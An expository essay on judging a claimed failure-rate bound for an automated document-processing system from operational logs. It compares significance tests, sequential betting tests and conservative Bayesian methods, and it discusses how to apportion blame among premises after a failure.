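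Mayo replies that this relies mainly on the reader's prior opinions. A Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes has shown nothing about his aim, even if it's quite plausible that he is a good shot. She thinks it matters whether the rival hypothesis was chosen before or after seeing the data, because people who are allowed to fit a rival afterwards will nearly always find one. Likelihood ratios don't reflect when the rival was chosen.

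Her objection applies to the 2,700 to 1, because 2.5 in 1,000 is the failure frequency in record B, and no other constant rate fits the record as well. But the objection makes little difference to the result. A reviewer who had named 2 in 1,000 before the system went into use would have got about 1,500 to 1, and one who had named 1.5 in 1,000 would still have got about 170 to 1. The hypothesis that exactly those 25 documents were bound to fail corresponds to the trick deck. Michael Lew, in a comment on Mayo's post, says that likelihoods are comparable only within one statistical model. In the office's case, that would be a model in which every run has the same chance of failing, so he would exclude this hypothesis.

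### Whether the cut-off is arbitrary

A reviewer who wants to reject the bound, and not just compare it with rivals, has to choose a threshold, and critics complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Genin concedes that no answer to the question of when data falsify a statistical hypothesis is entirely free of arbitrariness. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach go further, claiming in a passage that Phenomenal World (2018) quotes that judgements of significance "carry no inductive meaning at all" and therefore can't settle practical policy.

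Genin replies that whether a hypothesis can be falsified matters at least as much as when it has been. He calls a statistical hypothesis falsifiable if, for any chance of error above zero, some test wrongly rejects the hypothesis no more often than that and, if the hypothesis is false, becomes practically certain to reject it as data accumulate. He proves that stricter and looser versions of this definition cover the same hypotheses. The hypothesis that a coin isn't biased towards heads qualifies, and so does the claim that a system fails at most once in 1,000 runs. Two reviewers with different cut-offs may therefore disagree about whether this month's log refutes the bound, but if the failure rate is too high, both will eventually reject it.

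This is reassuring in the long run, but the office has to decide now. The best defence of a cut-off is that a yes-or-no decision needs one, as the statistician Christian Hennig remarks in a comment under one of Mayo's posts. Where the cut-off sits can also reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson's *Evidence in Classical Statistics* mentions that particle physicists announced the Higgs boson only when their results reached "five sigma", meaning that results that strong had a chance of roughly 1 in 3.5 million if there were no such particle. Record B would not meet that standard. For the physicists, the worst outcome was an embarrassing retraction, but an office that waited for five sigma would keep using a system that was probably mishandling more than twice as many documents as promised.

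The choice of line is serious only when different reasonable lines give different verdicts. For record B, they don't.

### What counts as a failure, and as a run

The reviewer has to decide what to count before calculating anything, and preferably before seeing the log. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies "safety" only to claims about safety-relevant failures. The most convenient public data on self-driving cars instead cover disengagements, in which the human driver takes over. Manufacturers testing cars in California have reported these since 2015, and *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses their rate as a proxy for reliability. But the 2019 paper warns that a fall in disengagements per mile doesn't imply that the cars have become safer. The drivers may have become more willing to wait before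 taking over.

The office's developers defined a failure as mishandling a document in a way that could do harm, but the reviewer still has to decide how to count some cases. A mistake that a clerk notices and corrects should count as a failure, because the claim was about the system, not the clerk. If the system crashes and processes the same document again, the reviewer has to decide whether that is one run or two, and apply the same rule to successful documents as to failed ones. Reviewers may be tempted to include doubtful runs but exclude doubtful failures, which would understate the failure rate.

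The calculation assumes independent runs, so it can mislead when failures share a cause. Suppose each fault in this office spoils a batch of five documents. The 25 failures in record B are then five events. At the claimed limit, the reviewer would expect two such events in 10,000 runs, and the chance of five or more is about 5%. Record B would then be borderline evidence against the claimed rate instead of overwhelming evidence.

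The count should also cover only one system under one set of conditions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a constant failure rate assumes a finished version in an unchanging environment. A thoroughly retrained component, a new software architecture or a move to another country may change the rate. If the developers replace the part of the system that reads the documents, the reviewer should restart the count. Otherwise, 10,000 good runs of the old version would lower the estimated failure rate of the new one.

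### Record B

The reviewer can judge such a count with a significance test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists these tests among the methods that researchers use most to estimate the failure rates of self-driving cars, along with conservative Bayesian methods and reliability growth models. For the office's log, the reviewer calculates how probable a record at least as bad would be if the rate were exactly the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. Rejecting that rate also rejects every lower rate, because lower rates make such a bad record even less probable.

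Record B has 25 failures in 10,000 runs, where ten would be expected at the claimed limit. At that rate, the chance of 25 or more failures is about 5 in 100,000. The reviewer also needs to know which rates remain reasonable. A two-sided 95% interval runs from the rate at which 25 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance to the rate at which 25 or fewer would have the same chance. This interval is about 1.6 to 3.7 failures per 1,000 runs, entirely above the claimed limit.

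The reviewer can then report one of three verdicts:

- Rejected: at the claimed limit, a record this bad has a probability below a line that the reviewer fixed beforehand.
- Not rejected: the probability is above the line, and there were enough runs that a system with a worrying failure rate would probably have crossed it.
- Undecided: there were too few runs for that, or the verdict depends on a choice that reasonable reviewers would make differently.

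If the runs were independent, record B justifies rejecting the bound. Keeping the bound would require accepting that a 1-in-20,000 event happened or finding an error in the count.

### Record A, and what a 5% line can settle

If the system fails at exactly the claimed maximum rate, the chance of a failure as early as the one in record A is 4.9%, so a reviewer using a 5% threshold rejects the bound. If the first failure had come two runs later, on the 52nd run, the chance would have been 5.07%, and the reviewer would not have rejected it. Two more successful documents don't make that much difference to whether the system is safe enough.

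Other choices also reverse the verdict. A two-sided 95% interval from one failure in 50 runs extends from about 1 in 2,000 to more than 1 in 10, which includes the claimed limit. A reviewer using a 1% significance level would not reject the bound either. The record favours even the best-fitting alternative rate, 1 in 50, over the claimed limit by a likelihood ratio of less than 8. According to another comment on Mayo's post, Royall treated ratios below 8 or 32 as too weak to distinguish two hypotheses.

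The reviewer could also add the developers' 3,000 failure-free test runs, but only if the tests resembled actual use, which needs separate investigation. The pooled record has one failure in 3,050 runs, a frequency of about a third of the claimed limit. A system exactly at the limit would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many runs, so the pooled record gives no reason to reject the bound.

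Record A doesn't support the bound as well as the clean test did, though. At 95% confidence, one failure in 3,050 runs gives an upper bound of about 1.6 in 1,000, which is above the claimed 1 in 1,000. To support the original claim at the same confidence level, the office would need about 4,750 runs in total with no second failure. The record therefore weakens the claim a little but doesn't give good grounds to reject it, so the sensible verdict is "undecided".

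A 5% line limits how often reviewers who apply it would reject a true claim. If many offices installed systems exactly at the limit, and every reviewer rejected the bound when the system failed within 50 runs, about one in twenty reviewers would reject a true claim. Like the confidence level on the laboratories' certificates, that figure describes the policy rather than this office's system.

### Checking too often

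The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the reviewer tests the record once. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates repeated testing. A tester tosses a fair coin up to 200 times and tests whether it is fair after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, using a 5% significance threshold each time. In 16.5% of 10,000 repetitions, the tester wrongly concluded that the coin was unfair.

Reviewers of safety cases are especially likely to test a bound repeatedly, since they tend to look at the log whenever something goes wrong. Suppose the office's reviewer tests the bound at every failure, with a 5% line. The reviewer rejects it if the first failure comes within 51 runs, the second within 355 or the third within 817. If the system is exactly at the limit, each of these has a chance of 5% or just under. The chance that at least one happens is about 11%, and it rises with each further failure tested. A reviewer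 who keeps testing this way is certain to reject the bound eventually.

Some significance tests depend on the stopping rule, the plan for when to stop collecting data. Two reviewers with identical logs can then reach different verdicts because one planned to look once and the other planned to keep looking. Critics such as Howson and Urbach object to these tests for that reason. The likelihood ratio between two rates chosen beforehand is the same for both reviewers. Royall counted that as an advantage, while Mayo thinks evidence should count for less when someone keeps trying until the result looks right.

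### Starting the count at the incident

A reviewer called in after a failure may start counting runs in the log from that failure, which guarantees that the count begins with a failure. One failure in one run then reflects only where the reviewer started counting, even though it looks like strong evidence against the claim because its chance at the claimed limit is 1 in 1,000.

The same mistake can be harder to see. Suppose the reviewer starts at an incident and finds another failure within the next 50 runs. For a system at the limit, with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of that is again about 4.9%. But in a log of 10,000 runs from the same system, the chance that at least two failures fall within 50 runs of each other is more than one in three. If people call the reviewer only when they notice such a pair, the 4.9% is meaningless.

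Developers can make the opposite mistake by starting the count just after the incident and reporting how many runs have gone well since. The count should start at a point unrelated to the failures, such as the day the system or its current version went into use, which avoids both mistakes. If nobody kept a proper log before the incident, the reviewer can begin a test in response to the incident and judge the bound only on the runs that follow.

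### Treating "not rejected" as support

If the office's system had handled its first 50 documents without a failure, that would have been very little evidence that it met the claimed bound. A system that fails once in 100 runs, ten times the claimed limit, has about a 60% chance of handling 50 documents without a failure.

Olszewski and Sandroni give an example of how easily a claim can survive a test. Alice wants to know what colours of ball are in an urn, so she hires Bob, who may know nothing about it. To get a testable claim, she makes him name one colour as impossible and fines him if the ball she draws is that colour. If there are ten possible colours and Bob picks one at random, he has a 90% chance of escaping the fine, whatever is in the urn. His claim is falsifiable, but its survival is not evidence that he knew anything about the urn.

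Genin advises that a tester who fails to reject a hypothesis should suspend judgement about it. To support a claim that a rate is low, the tester has to reject the opposite claim. For self-driving cars, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that the car's rate of fatal accidents is higher than the tolerable one, and calculates how far the car must drive to reject it. The required distance ranges from 2.99 times the distance in which one would expect a single fatal accident at the tolerable rate, for 95% confidence (the rule of three again), to 9.21 times that distance, for about 99.99%.

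For 10,000 runs in the office, with 5% lines in both directions, the possible records divide as follows:

| Failures in 10,000 runs | Rates the reviewer can reject | What happens to the bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 in 1,000 and above | The record supports it |
| 5 to 15 | Neither side of the limit | The record neither supports nor rejects it |
| 16 or more | 1 in 1,000 and below | The reviewer rejects it |

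Ten failures, the number expected at the limit, fall in the middle row. The reviewer has no reason to reject the claimed bound, but the 95% upper bound from that record alone is about 1.7 in 1,000. A safety case that cites the record as fresh evidence for 1 in 1,000 overstates the evidence.

### A test that allows continuous checking

An office that has just installed a system can't realistically wait until the 10,000th document to look at the log. Statisticians have developed tests that let people check the results after every run. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) states that a 5% test of this kind has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, no matter when the tester stops.

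*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) explains these tests in the usual way, by imagining a bettor. In the office's case, the bettor starts with one pound and bets before every run that the failure rate is 2 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. After each run, the bettor's money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio for that run. A failure doubles the money because it is twice as probable at the higher rate. A success multiplies the money by 0.998/0.999, a loss of about a tenth of a penny in the pound.

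If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1

so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the bettor loses on average. The reviewer rejects the bound if the money ever reaches £20. In a fair game, the chance of that is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the bettor could plan to stop on reaching £20 and would end up with more than a pound on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. For a 1% test, the target would be £100.

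After record B's 25 failures and 9,975 successes, the bettor has

2^25 × (0.998/0.999)^9975

or about £1,500, so the reviewer rejects the bound easily. The record gives only the totals, but if the failures came at regular intervals, one every 400 runs, the money passed £20 at the 11th failure, on run 4,400. The reviewer could have stopped relying on the bound before the log was half as long. In record A, the bettor has only about £1.90 after the failure on the 50th run. Even a bettor who had somehow chosen 1 in 50 as the rival would have less than £8, so the reviewer would keep watching.

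This test meets some of the demands of both sides in the dispute over likelihoods. The bettor's money is a likelihood ratio, which is how Royall would measure evidence. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also interprets it as a measure of evidence, in a test that warns when software has lost track of an object. The test also has a guaranteed error rate, but only if the bettor chooses each bet before seeing the result, which rules out choosing a bet to fit the result.

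A reviewer who can look at the record at any time needs more failures to reject the claimed rate. At run 10,000, the bettor needs 19 failures to have £20, whereas a reviewer who looks only once needs 16. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) criticises betting tests because they often lose a lot of power when there is a fixed maximum number of runs. The choice of rival rate also matters, because a bettor who backs 2 in 1,000 tends to lose money in the long run if the true rate is below about 1.4 in 1,000, even though such a rate may break the bound. Some versions of the test, including the one in *Bayes with No Shame*, reduce this problem by adjusting the bets as the results come in. In the coin simulation, the *Bayes with No Shame* version wrongly rejected the fair coin only 3.1% of the time.

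The office can avoid the loss of power if it is willing to set a deadline. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* credits Koning and Van Meer with showing how, in suitable cases, to make an ordinary fixed-length test valid under continuous checking without weakening it. This is simple for a count of failures. The reviewer plans to reject the bound if there are 16 failures by run 10,000, checks the log continuously, and rejects the bound as soon as the 16th failure arrives, since later successes can't reduce the count. If the failures in record B are evenly spaced, the 16th arrives on run 6,400, later than the bettor's rejection on run 4,400. The bettor can also continue past run 10,000 for as long as the office uses the same version of the system. After a major update, the bettor starts again with one pound, and each restart adds another chance of up to 5% of rejecting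 a true bound.

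## Revising confidence after a failure

The significance test was inconclusive for record A, but the office's safety case quotes a confidence level of 95%, and the developers need to know whether they can still quote it. They can recalculate it using Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the new evidence arrives. The assessor multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the record at that failure rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior.

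### Record A with a uniform prior

The simplest prior is uniform, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, the developers' claim has a 95% probability after the 3,000 clean tests.

If the test documents were like the ones in use, the assessor can again pool them with record A, which makes one failure in 3,050 runs. With a uniform prior and one failure in n runs, the probability that the failure rate is above p is

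(1 − p)^(n + 1) + (n + 1) × p × (1 − p)^n

The first term is the doubt that would remain if all n runs had succeeded, and the second is the doubt the failure adds. For n = 3,050 and p = 0.001, the terms are 0.047 and 0.144, so the claim now has a 19% chance of being false.

| | After 3,000 clean tests | After record A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 81% |
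| Upper bound on the rate, with 95% probability | 1.00 in 1,000 | 1.55 in 1,000 |
| Expected rate | 0.33 in 1,000 | 0.66 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a failure in the next 100 runs | 3.2% | 6.2% |

The expected failure rate is (r + 1)/(n + 2) for r failures in n runs, so a first failure roughly doubles it. The figures depend only on the totals, so they would be the same if the system had failed on its first document in use and then handled 49 correctly.

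The failure has undermined the claim but not refuted it. The claim is still about four times as likely to be true as false, but the developers no longer have the evidence for 95% confidence. About 1,700 more runs without a failure would restore that confidence.

### Counting the failure after a repair

If the developers repair the fault behind record A, they may feel that the failure belongs to a system that no longer exists. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss this problem for a nuclear reactor's protection software. The utility company had to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, which takes 4,602 failure-free demands with a uniform prior. If the software failed during the test, the regulator wanted the company to remove the fault and repeat the whole test. The regulator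 thought this was cautious because it gave no credit for the successes before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright point out that restarting the test after a repair also ignores the failure. A system that kept retaking the test would eventually pass even if nobody repaired it. They propose counting both the earlier successes and the failure, and assuming that the repair left the failure rate unchanged. With one failure, the software then needs 6,635 demands in total. If it fails on the first demand, it must handle another 6,634, and if it fails on the 1,000th, another 5,635. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more, which is fewer than the original test required even though the software has just failed.

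They would prefer a requirement about future runs, partly because it avoids this result. For example, the regulator could require a probability of about 99% that the software will handle its next 46 demands without a failure. Meeting that requirement also takes 4,602 demands if none fails, but 9,229 in total if one does. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the original test, the software must handle another 4,627 without failing. They prove that with this kind of requirement the next test is always longer than the one the software failed, provided the requirement covers more than one future demand.

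The office's figures follow the same pattern. After the clean tests, the system had a 96.8% chance of processing its next 100 documents without a failure. Record A lowers this to 93.8%, and it takes about 3,000 more clean runs, as many as in the original test, to get back to 96.8%.

Littlewood and Wright argue that this is fair to the developers, even though removing a fault should make the system more reliable, because nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the failure rate. The little evidence they know of suggests that the contributions of individual faults differ by several orders of magnitude and can be very small, so even a perfect repair may have barely improved reliability.

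They worry more about a bad repair, which could introduce a new fault and make the system worse by any amount. Their calculation doesn't allow for this, so they admit it isn't cautious enough. The regulator therefore had some reason to treat the repaired software as new.

A reviewer could calculate both requirements and insist on the longer one. For the office's original claim, starting fresh requires about 3,000 clean runs, while pooling the record requires only 1,700 more, so starting fresh is stricter. If the system had instead failed on its 50th test run, pooling would require about 4,700 more runs and would be stricter.

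### How bad the remaining doubt could be

Littlewood and Wright have another reason for distrusting bounds on the failure rate. Someone who is 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 may have no idea how high it is if they are wrong. Littlewood and Wright think it would be rash to behave as if the rate were 1 in 1,000 just because 99% is high.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, turn this worry into a formula. The probability that the next run ends in a failure is at most

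pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

Here qL is the claimed limit on the failure rate, pL is the probability that the claim is true, and qH is the highest failure rate the assessor considers possible if the claim is false. The formula gives an upper bound on the expected failure rate that accounts for doubt about the claim.

Their example is a claim of one failure in a billion runs, which the assessor is 99% sure of. If the claim is wrong, the assessor is confident that the rate is still no worse than 1 in 1,000. The bound is then

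0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Tightening the claim to one failure in a trillion runs would therefore make no noticeable difference, whereas raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% would lower the bound tenfold. An assessor who can't rule out even a system that always fails has to set qH to 1, and the bound rises to 1 in 100.

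Experience without accidents lowers the bound slowly. An assessor who is initially 80% sure of a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free runs before the bound falls to 1 in 10,000.

The formula is meant for a new system, and it gives odd results if applied mechanically to the office. If the assessor sets qH to 1 in 10 and has 81% confidence in the claim, the bound is about 20 failures in 1,000 runs, thirty times the expected rate in the table. But a system that fails once in ten runs would almost never complete 3,000 tests without a failure, so the assessor should not still treat that rate as plausible. The assessor has to revise qH in light of the evidence, and working out how requires thinking more carefully about the prior.

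### Why the prior matters

Suppose three assessors have looked at the test results and the design of the office's system, and each is 95% sure that the developers' claim is true before seeing record A. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each thinks only two failure rates are possible. All three give a 5% probability to a rate of 1 in 500, but they disagree about what the rate is if the claim is true.

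| Rate if the claim is true | Confidence before record A | Confidence after record A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 51% |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 1% |

The assessor who had the highest opinion of the system before the failure has the least confidence in it afterwards. A system that fails once in a million runs would very rarely fail in its first 50, so this assessor must conclude that the system is almost certainly bad. The first assessor expected occasional failures and learns little from this one.

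Readers can't work out how much a failure should change a safety case's 95% confidence from that figure alone. The change also depends on how the assessor divided the 95% among the failure rates that satisfy the claim. Safety cases rarely mention this division, and assessors may never have thought about it.

The uniform prior settles the question by assumption, using starting beliefs that few engineers would hold about a finished product. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns against choosing any complete prior because it looks plausible or simplifies the mathematics, since this adds assumptions that the assessor has no evidence for. Those assumptions may do no harm when data are plentiful, but safety-critical systems fail so rarely that they can determine the answer.

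### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor specify only part of the prior, namely the few beliefs that the evidence can justify. One such belief might be that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000 with a probability of 99%. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief. The method updates all of them on the record and reports the result that is worst for the system. Theorems identify the prior that gives this result, so nobody has to check them one at a time.

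Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in their 2011 paper for records without failures. They ask how probable it is that the next run will fail. Before the assessor has seen any runs, the worst prior consistent with the stated belief assigns 99% probability to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1% to a system that always fails. Under this prior, the next run has about a 1 in 95 chance of failing, a figure too high to be of much use.

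One clean run rules out a system that always fails, so the worst case must now assign the doubtful 1% to a lower failure rate. If that rate is still very high, further clean runs soon eliminate it and the assessor becomes too optimistic. If it is very low, it adds little to the probability of failure. The worst rate is therefore high enough to matter but low enough to be plausible after the clean runs. After 50 clean runs it is about 1 in 50, and the worst-case probability that the next run fails has dropped to 0.000573. After 1,000 clean runs, that probability is 0.000504. It never falls below 1 in 2,000, because the assessor's only stated belief doesn't support a lower figure.

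The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to know, so a cautious assessor has to find it again for each new question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that a prior that is worst for the expected failure rate can give an overoptimistic probability that a bound is true, and vice versa.

The same paper extends the method to records with failures. Suppose that an assessor of the office's system is 90% sure, from the design and the way the developers worked, that it fails at most once in 10,000 runs. The assessor is also certain that no such system can do better than one failure in a million. The worst prior again has only two points. It puts the 90% on whichever good rate makes the record least probable, and the 10% on whichever rate above the claimed limit makes the record most probable. If G and B are the probabilities of the record at those two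 rates, the worst-case confidence in the claim is

0.9 × G / (0.9 × G + 0.1 × B)

For the 3,000 clean tests, the least favourable good rate is the highest one, 1 in 10,000. G is then 0.74 and B is 0.05, which gives 99.3% confidence, partly because of the assessor's strong opinion of the system.

After record A, confidence in the claim is lowest if we assume that a system meeting the claim has the lowest failure rate considered, 1 in a million. Such a system had only about a 1 in a million chance of producing this exact record, with its one failure at that point in the sequence, while a system with a failure rate just above the claimed bound had about a 47 in a million chance. The worst-case confidence therefore falls to 16%, and it takes about 4,600 more runs without failure to bring it back to 95%.

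The method switches priors between the two calculations, but the drop to 16% doesn't depend on the switch. Someone who had put the whole 90% on 1 in a million from the start would have been 99.4% confident after the tests, and would also have dropped to 16% after the failure.

### What one failure costs under different priors

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare this method with the uniform prior. They use Littlewood and Wright's target of a roughly 99% probability that the next 46 runs will all succeed. With the uniform prior, reaching this target takes 4,602 runs if none fails and 9,229 if one does.

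The conservative calculation uses only part of the uniform prior. The failure rate has a probability of 1 in a million of being at most 1 in a million, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 of being at most 1 in 10,000. Otherwise it is above 1 in 10,000, and the assessor has no opinion about how far above. With this prior, the software needs 46,861 runs without a failure, or 52,320 runs with one failure.

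These totals are so high mainly because the assessor initially gives the software only a 0.01% chance of failing as rarely as once in 10,000 runs. The failure adds 12% to the total, compared with 100% under the uniform prior. But the size of the increase also depends on which beliefs the assessor keeps. If the second boundary is at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, one failure raises the total from 40,440 to 62,567, or by about 55%.

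A less demanding boundary, such as 1 in 1,000, can make the 99% target impossible to reach. After a failure, under the worst prior, even a very long clean record can be attributed to a system that fails once in 1,000 runs, because the assessor has expressed no detailed belief about anything better. That system has only a 95.5% chance of handling the next 46 runs, so the assessor will never get to 99%, however long the system goes on working.

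### How one failure can reduce confidence to zero

The office's assessor was certain that the system couldn't be better than one failure in a million runs. That sounds like an unimportant belief, since nobody was worried that the system might be too good, and it has no effect on the result as long as the record is clean. After a failure, it matters a great deal:

| Lowest rate the assessor considers possible | Worst-case confidence after record A | Further clean runs to restore 95% |
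|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 16% | about 4,600 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.02% | about 11,500 |
| Zero | 0% | no number is enough |

In the last row, the worst prior puts all 90% on a failure rate of zero. The failure rules out that rate and leaves only rates that violate the claim, so the probability of the claim falls to zero. More failure-free runs can't raise it, because Bayesian updating only moves probability between rates that are still possible, and none of those satisfies the claim.

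A failure is awkward for developers who argue that their software has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts may find such an argument easier to support than a claim about a tiny failure rate. If a program does something simple, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification, an expert can reasonably say that the developers may have got it completely right. It is harder to say what evidence would show that a complicated program has faults but fails only once in ten million runs.

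The belief also helps a lot while there are no failures. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the worst-case probability that the next run fails is 0.000519. If the expert is also 90% sure that the software has no faults, that probability is 0.000027, about a twentieth as much.

As in Rushby's example of software that was probably free of faults, the first genuine failure removes all of that benefit. The other five percentage points, for software with faults but a low failure rate, don't help either. The expert hasn't said how low that rate might be, so the worst prior can put it so close to zero that a failure would have been almost impossible. That leaves only the 5% for bad software, and all the expert has said about bad software is that it fails more than once in 2,000 runs. Salako and Muhammad explain that the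 most cautious reading of such a record is that the software is close to completely unreliable and its earlier successes were luck.

They also say the expert could prevent this with evidence for at least one more belief, about how likely the software is to be very reliable but imperfect. For instance, the expert might have reason to believe there is a 2% probability that the failure rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000. Even in the worst prior, that 2% would sit at a failure rate of at least 1 in 100,000, so a failure would no longer rule out the possibility that the software is very reliable. Developers who argue that their software is fault-free would do well to prepare such a fallback before the first failure, so that nobody can accuse them of inventing it to save the claim.

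### Recording the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a more detailed log can make it harder for an assessor to regain confidence after a failure. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that decides whether to let the car continue its planned movement or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by letting the car continue when there is danger (a false negative).

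In one example, an assessor is 90% sure, before a monitor goes into use, that its total failure rate is about one in nine billion decisions, and certain that the rate is not below some tiny minimum. The monitor then works for a long time and fails once. If the log records only that it failed, a finite number of further successes brings the assessor's worst-case confidence back to 95%. If the log also records the type of failure, that confidence is zero, and further successes don't raise it.

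The reason is the same as for fault-free software. The assessor has set a minimum for the two types together but not for each one, so the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that produces only false positives. Under the worst prior, this is the only kind of good monitor, so a false negative in the log rules out the possibility that the monitor is good.

Confidence can recover only if the assessor is certain that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each of the two ways. In their example, the minimum rate for each type of failure is one in a quadrillion (10^−15) decisions. Evidence for such a minimum could come from similar systems. They cite tests in which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making mistakes, and accept that this kind of evidence makes the belief defensible but does not prove it.

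Confidence still recovers slowly. If the monitor had failed after about 900 billion correct decisions, it would need to make about ten trillion more to restore confidence. An assessor who ignored the type of failure would require roughly a thousandth as many.

Operators should still keep detailed logs. The worst-case calculation is cautious only relative to the evidence it uses, so an assessor who leaves out the type of failure can get a result that is much too optimistic. When the log doesn't give the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. The extra detail makes no difference as long as there are no failures.

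The office could have the same problem, because its system might misfile a document or alter the text. If the assessor's minimum of one failure in a million covers both kinds of failure together, then under the worst prior, a good system may never alter a text. An altered document on the 50th run would then reduce the worst-case confidence from 16% to zero.

### Whether worst-case priors are too harsh

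Hardly anyone believes that a system has one of exactly two failure rates, and it seems unreasonable to have no confidence in software that has worked thousands of times and failed once. Bishop and colleagues call their method too conservative to be useful when the assessor has only prior beliefs and no operating record. They also think that after a long record without failures, a real expert would believe in a lower failure rate than the method allows.

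In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad call the complaint about zero confidence misguided, because the method's results can be no more pessimistic than the assessor's stated beliefs permit. A result of zero means the assessor has given no reason to rule out terrible software, and anyone who wants a better result should find evidence for a further belief. In their 2026 paper, they add that nobody is expected to hold the worst prior, but the doubts it produces are legitimate because an assessor could have held it without contradicting the available evidence.

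Worst-case priors do not always require more evidence than other methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calculates how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatal accident to show, at 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. An ordinary confidence calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, even with the worst prior that fits this belief. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The method requires much more evidence after an accident. For a somewhat stricter claim and one fatality, the assessor who is 90% sure needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for the uniform prior.

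The authors reply convincingly that zero confidence means the stated beliefs don't support the claim. It gives no reason to think the software is bad, so a reviewer who reported "0% confidence" without this explanation would mislead people.

The reply is weaker on the choice of a minimum failure rate. After record A, the office's worst-case confidence is 16% if the assessor thinks the best possible system fails once in a million runs, and 0.02% if the assessor thinks it fails once in a billion. The office could not feasibly run enough tests to tell those two rates apart. Bishop and colleagues remark that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme ends of a probability distribution, and after a failure the worst-case confidence depends on such an estimate.

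The method also relies on assumptions about the runs, such as their independence. Salako and Muhammad (2026) repeat one of their calculations for an assessor who isn't sure that the runs are independent. Clean runs raise the worst-case confidence at first, but eventually further clean runs lower it towards zero, because a very long series of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

Salako and Muhammad advise assessors to repeat the calculation for all the values they could reasonably defend and see whether the conclusion changes. For record A, both calculations give less than 95% confidence, so the developers should stop quoting that figure. The uniform prior gives 81%, and the conservative calculation gives at most 93% even if the assessor assumes that a good system fails exactly once in 10,000 runs. The number of clean runs the developers need before they can quote 95% again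 might be 1,700, 4,600 or 11,500, and they can't settle on one without defending a prior.

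## Finding which premise failed

Pooling the test runs with the runs in use assumes that the developers tested the same system the office uses, on the same kind of work. If they didn't, the pooled figures mean little, and the original bound may never have applied to the office. After a bad record, someone has to find out which premise was false, if any was. Logic alone can't identify it, because a failed prediction counts against all the premises together.

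### Dividing the blame

Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Sober (2004) distinguishes two versions of their view in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*. In the stricter version, evidence can confirm or disconfirm only a whole set of premises. The milder version allows evidence to bear on a single premise, but only if it bears on the others in the same way. Defenders of both versions accept that scientists often blame one premise and spare another, but they attribute this to a preference for simple or familiar theories.

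Probability theory offers a way to divide the blame using the evidence. Suppose a claim depends on ten independent premises, each with a 1% chance of being false, and the claim is false exactly when at least one premise is. The chance that some premise is false is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.56%. Once the claim turns out to be false, the chance that any particular premise is false becomes

0.01 / 0.0956 = 10.5%

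So each premise is still almost 90% likely to be true, even though at least one of them must be false. They are equally likely to be false now only because they were equally doubtful to begin with. If one premise had started with a 10% chance of being false, it would now have a 56% chance, and the other nine would have 5.6% each. This is a good reason to check the least trusted premise first.

The philosopher Michael Strevens published a general version of this reasoning in 2001. If a hypothesis is 90% probable, an independent auxiliary assumption is 60% probable, and an observation shows that they can't both be true, the probability of the hypothesis falls to 78% and that of the assumption to 13%. Strevens treats the observation as if it only ruled out that combination. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. It is safe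 if the observation was equally probable under every remaining combination, which is usually not the case.

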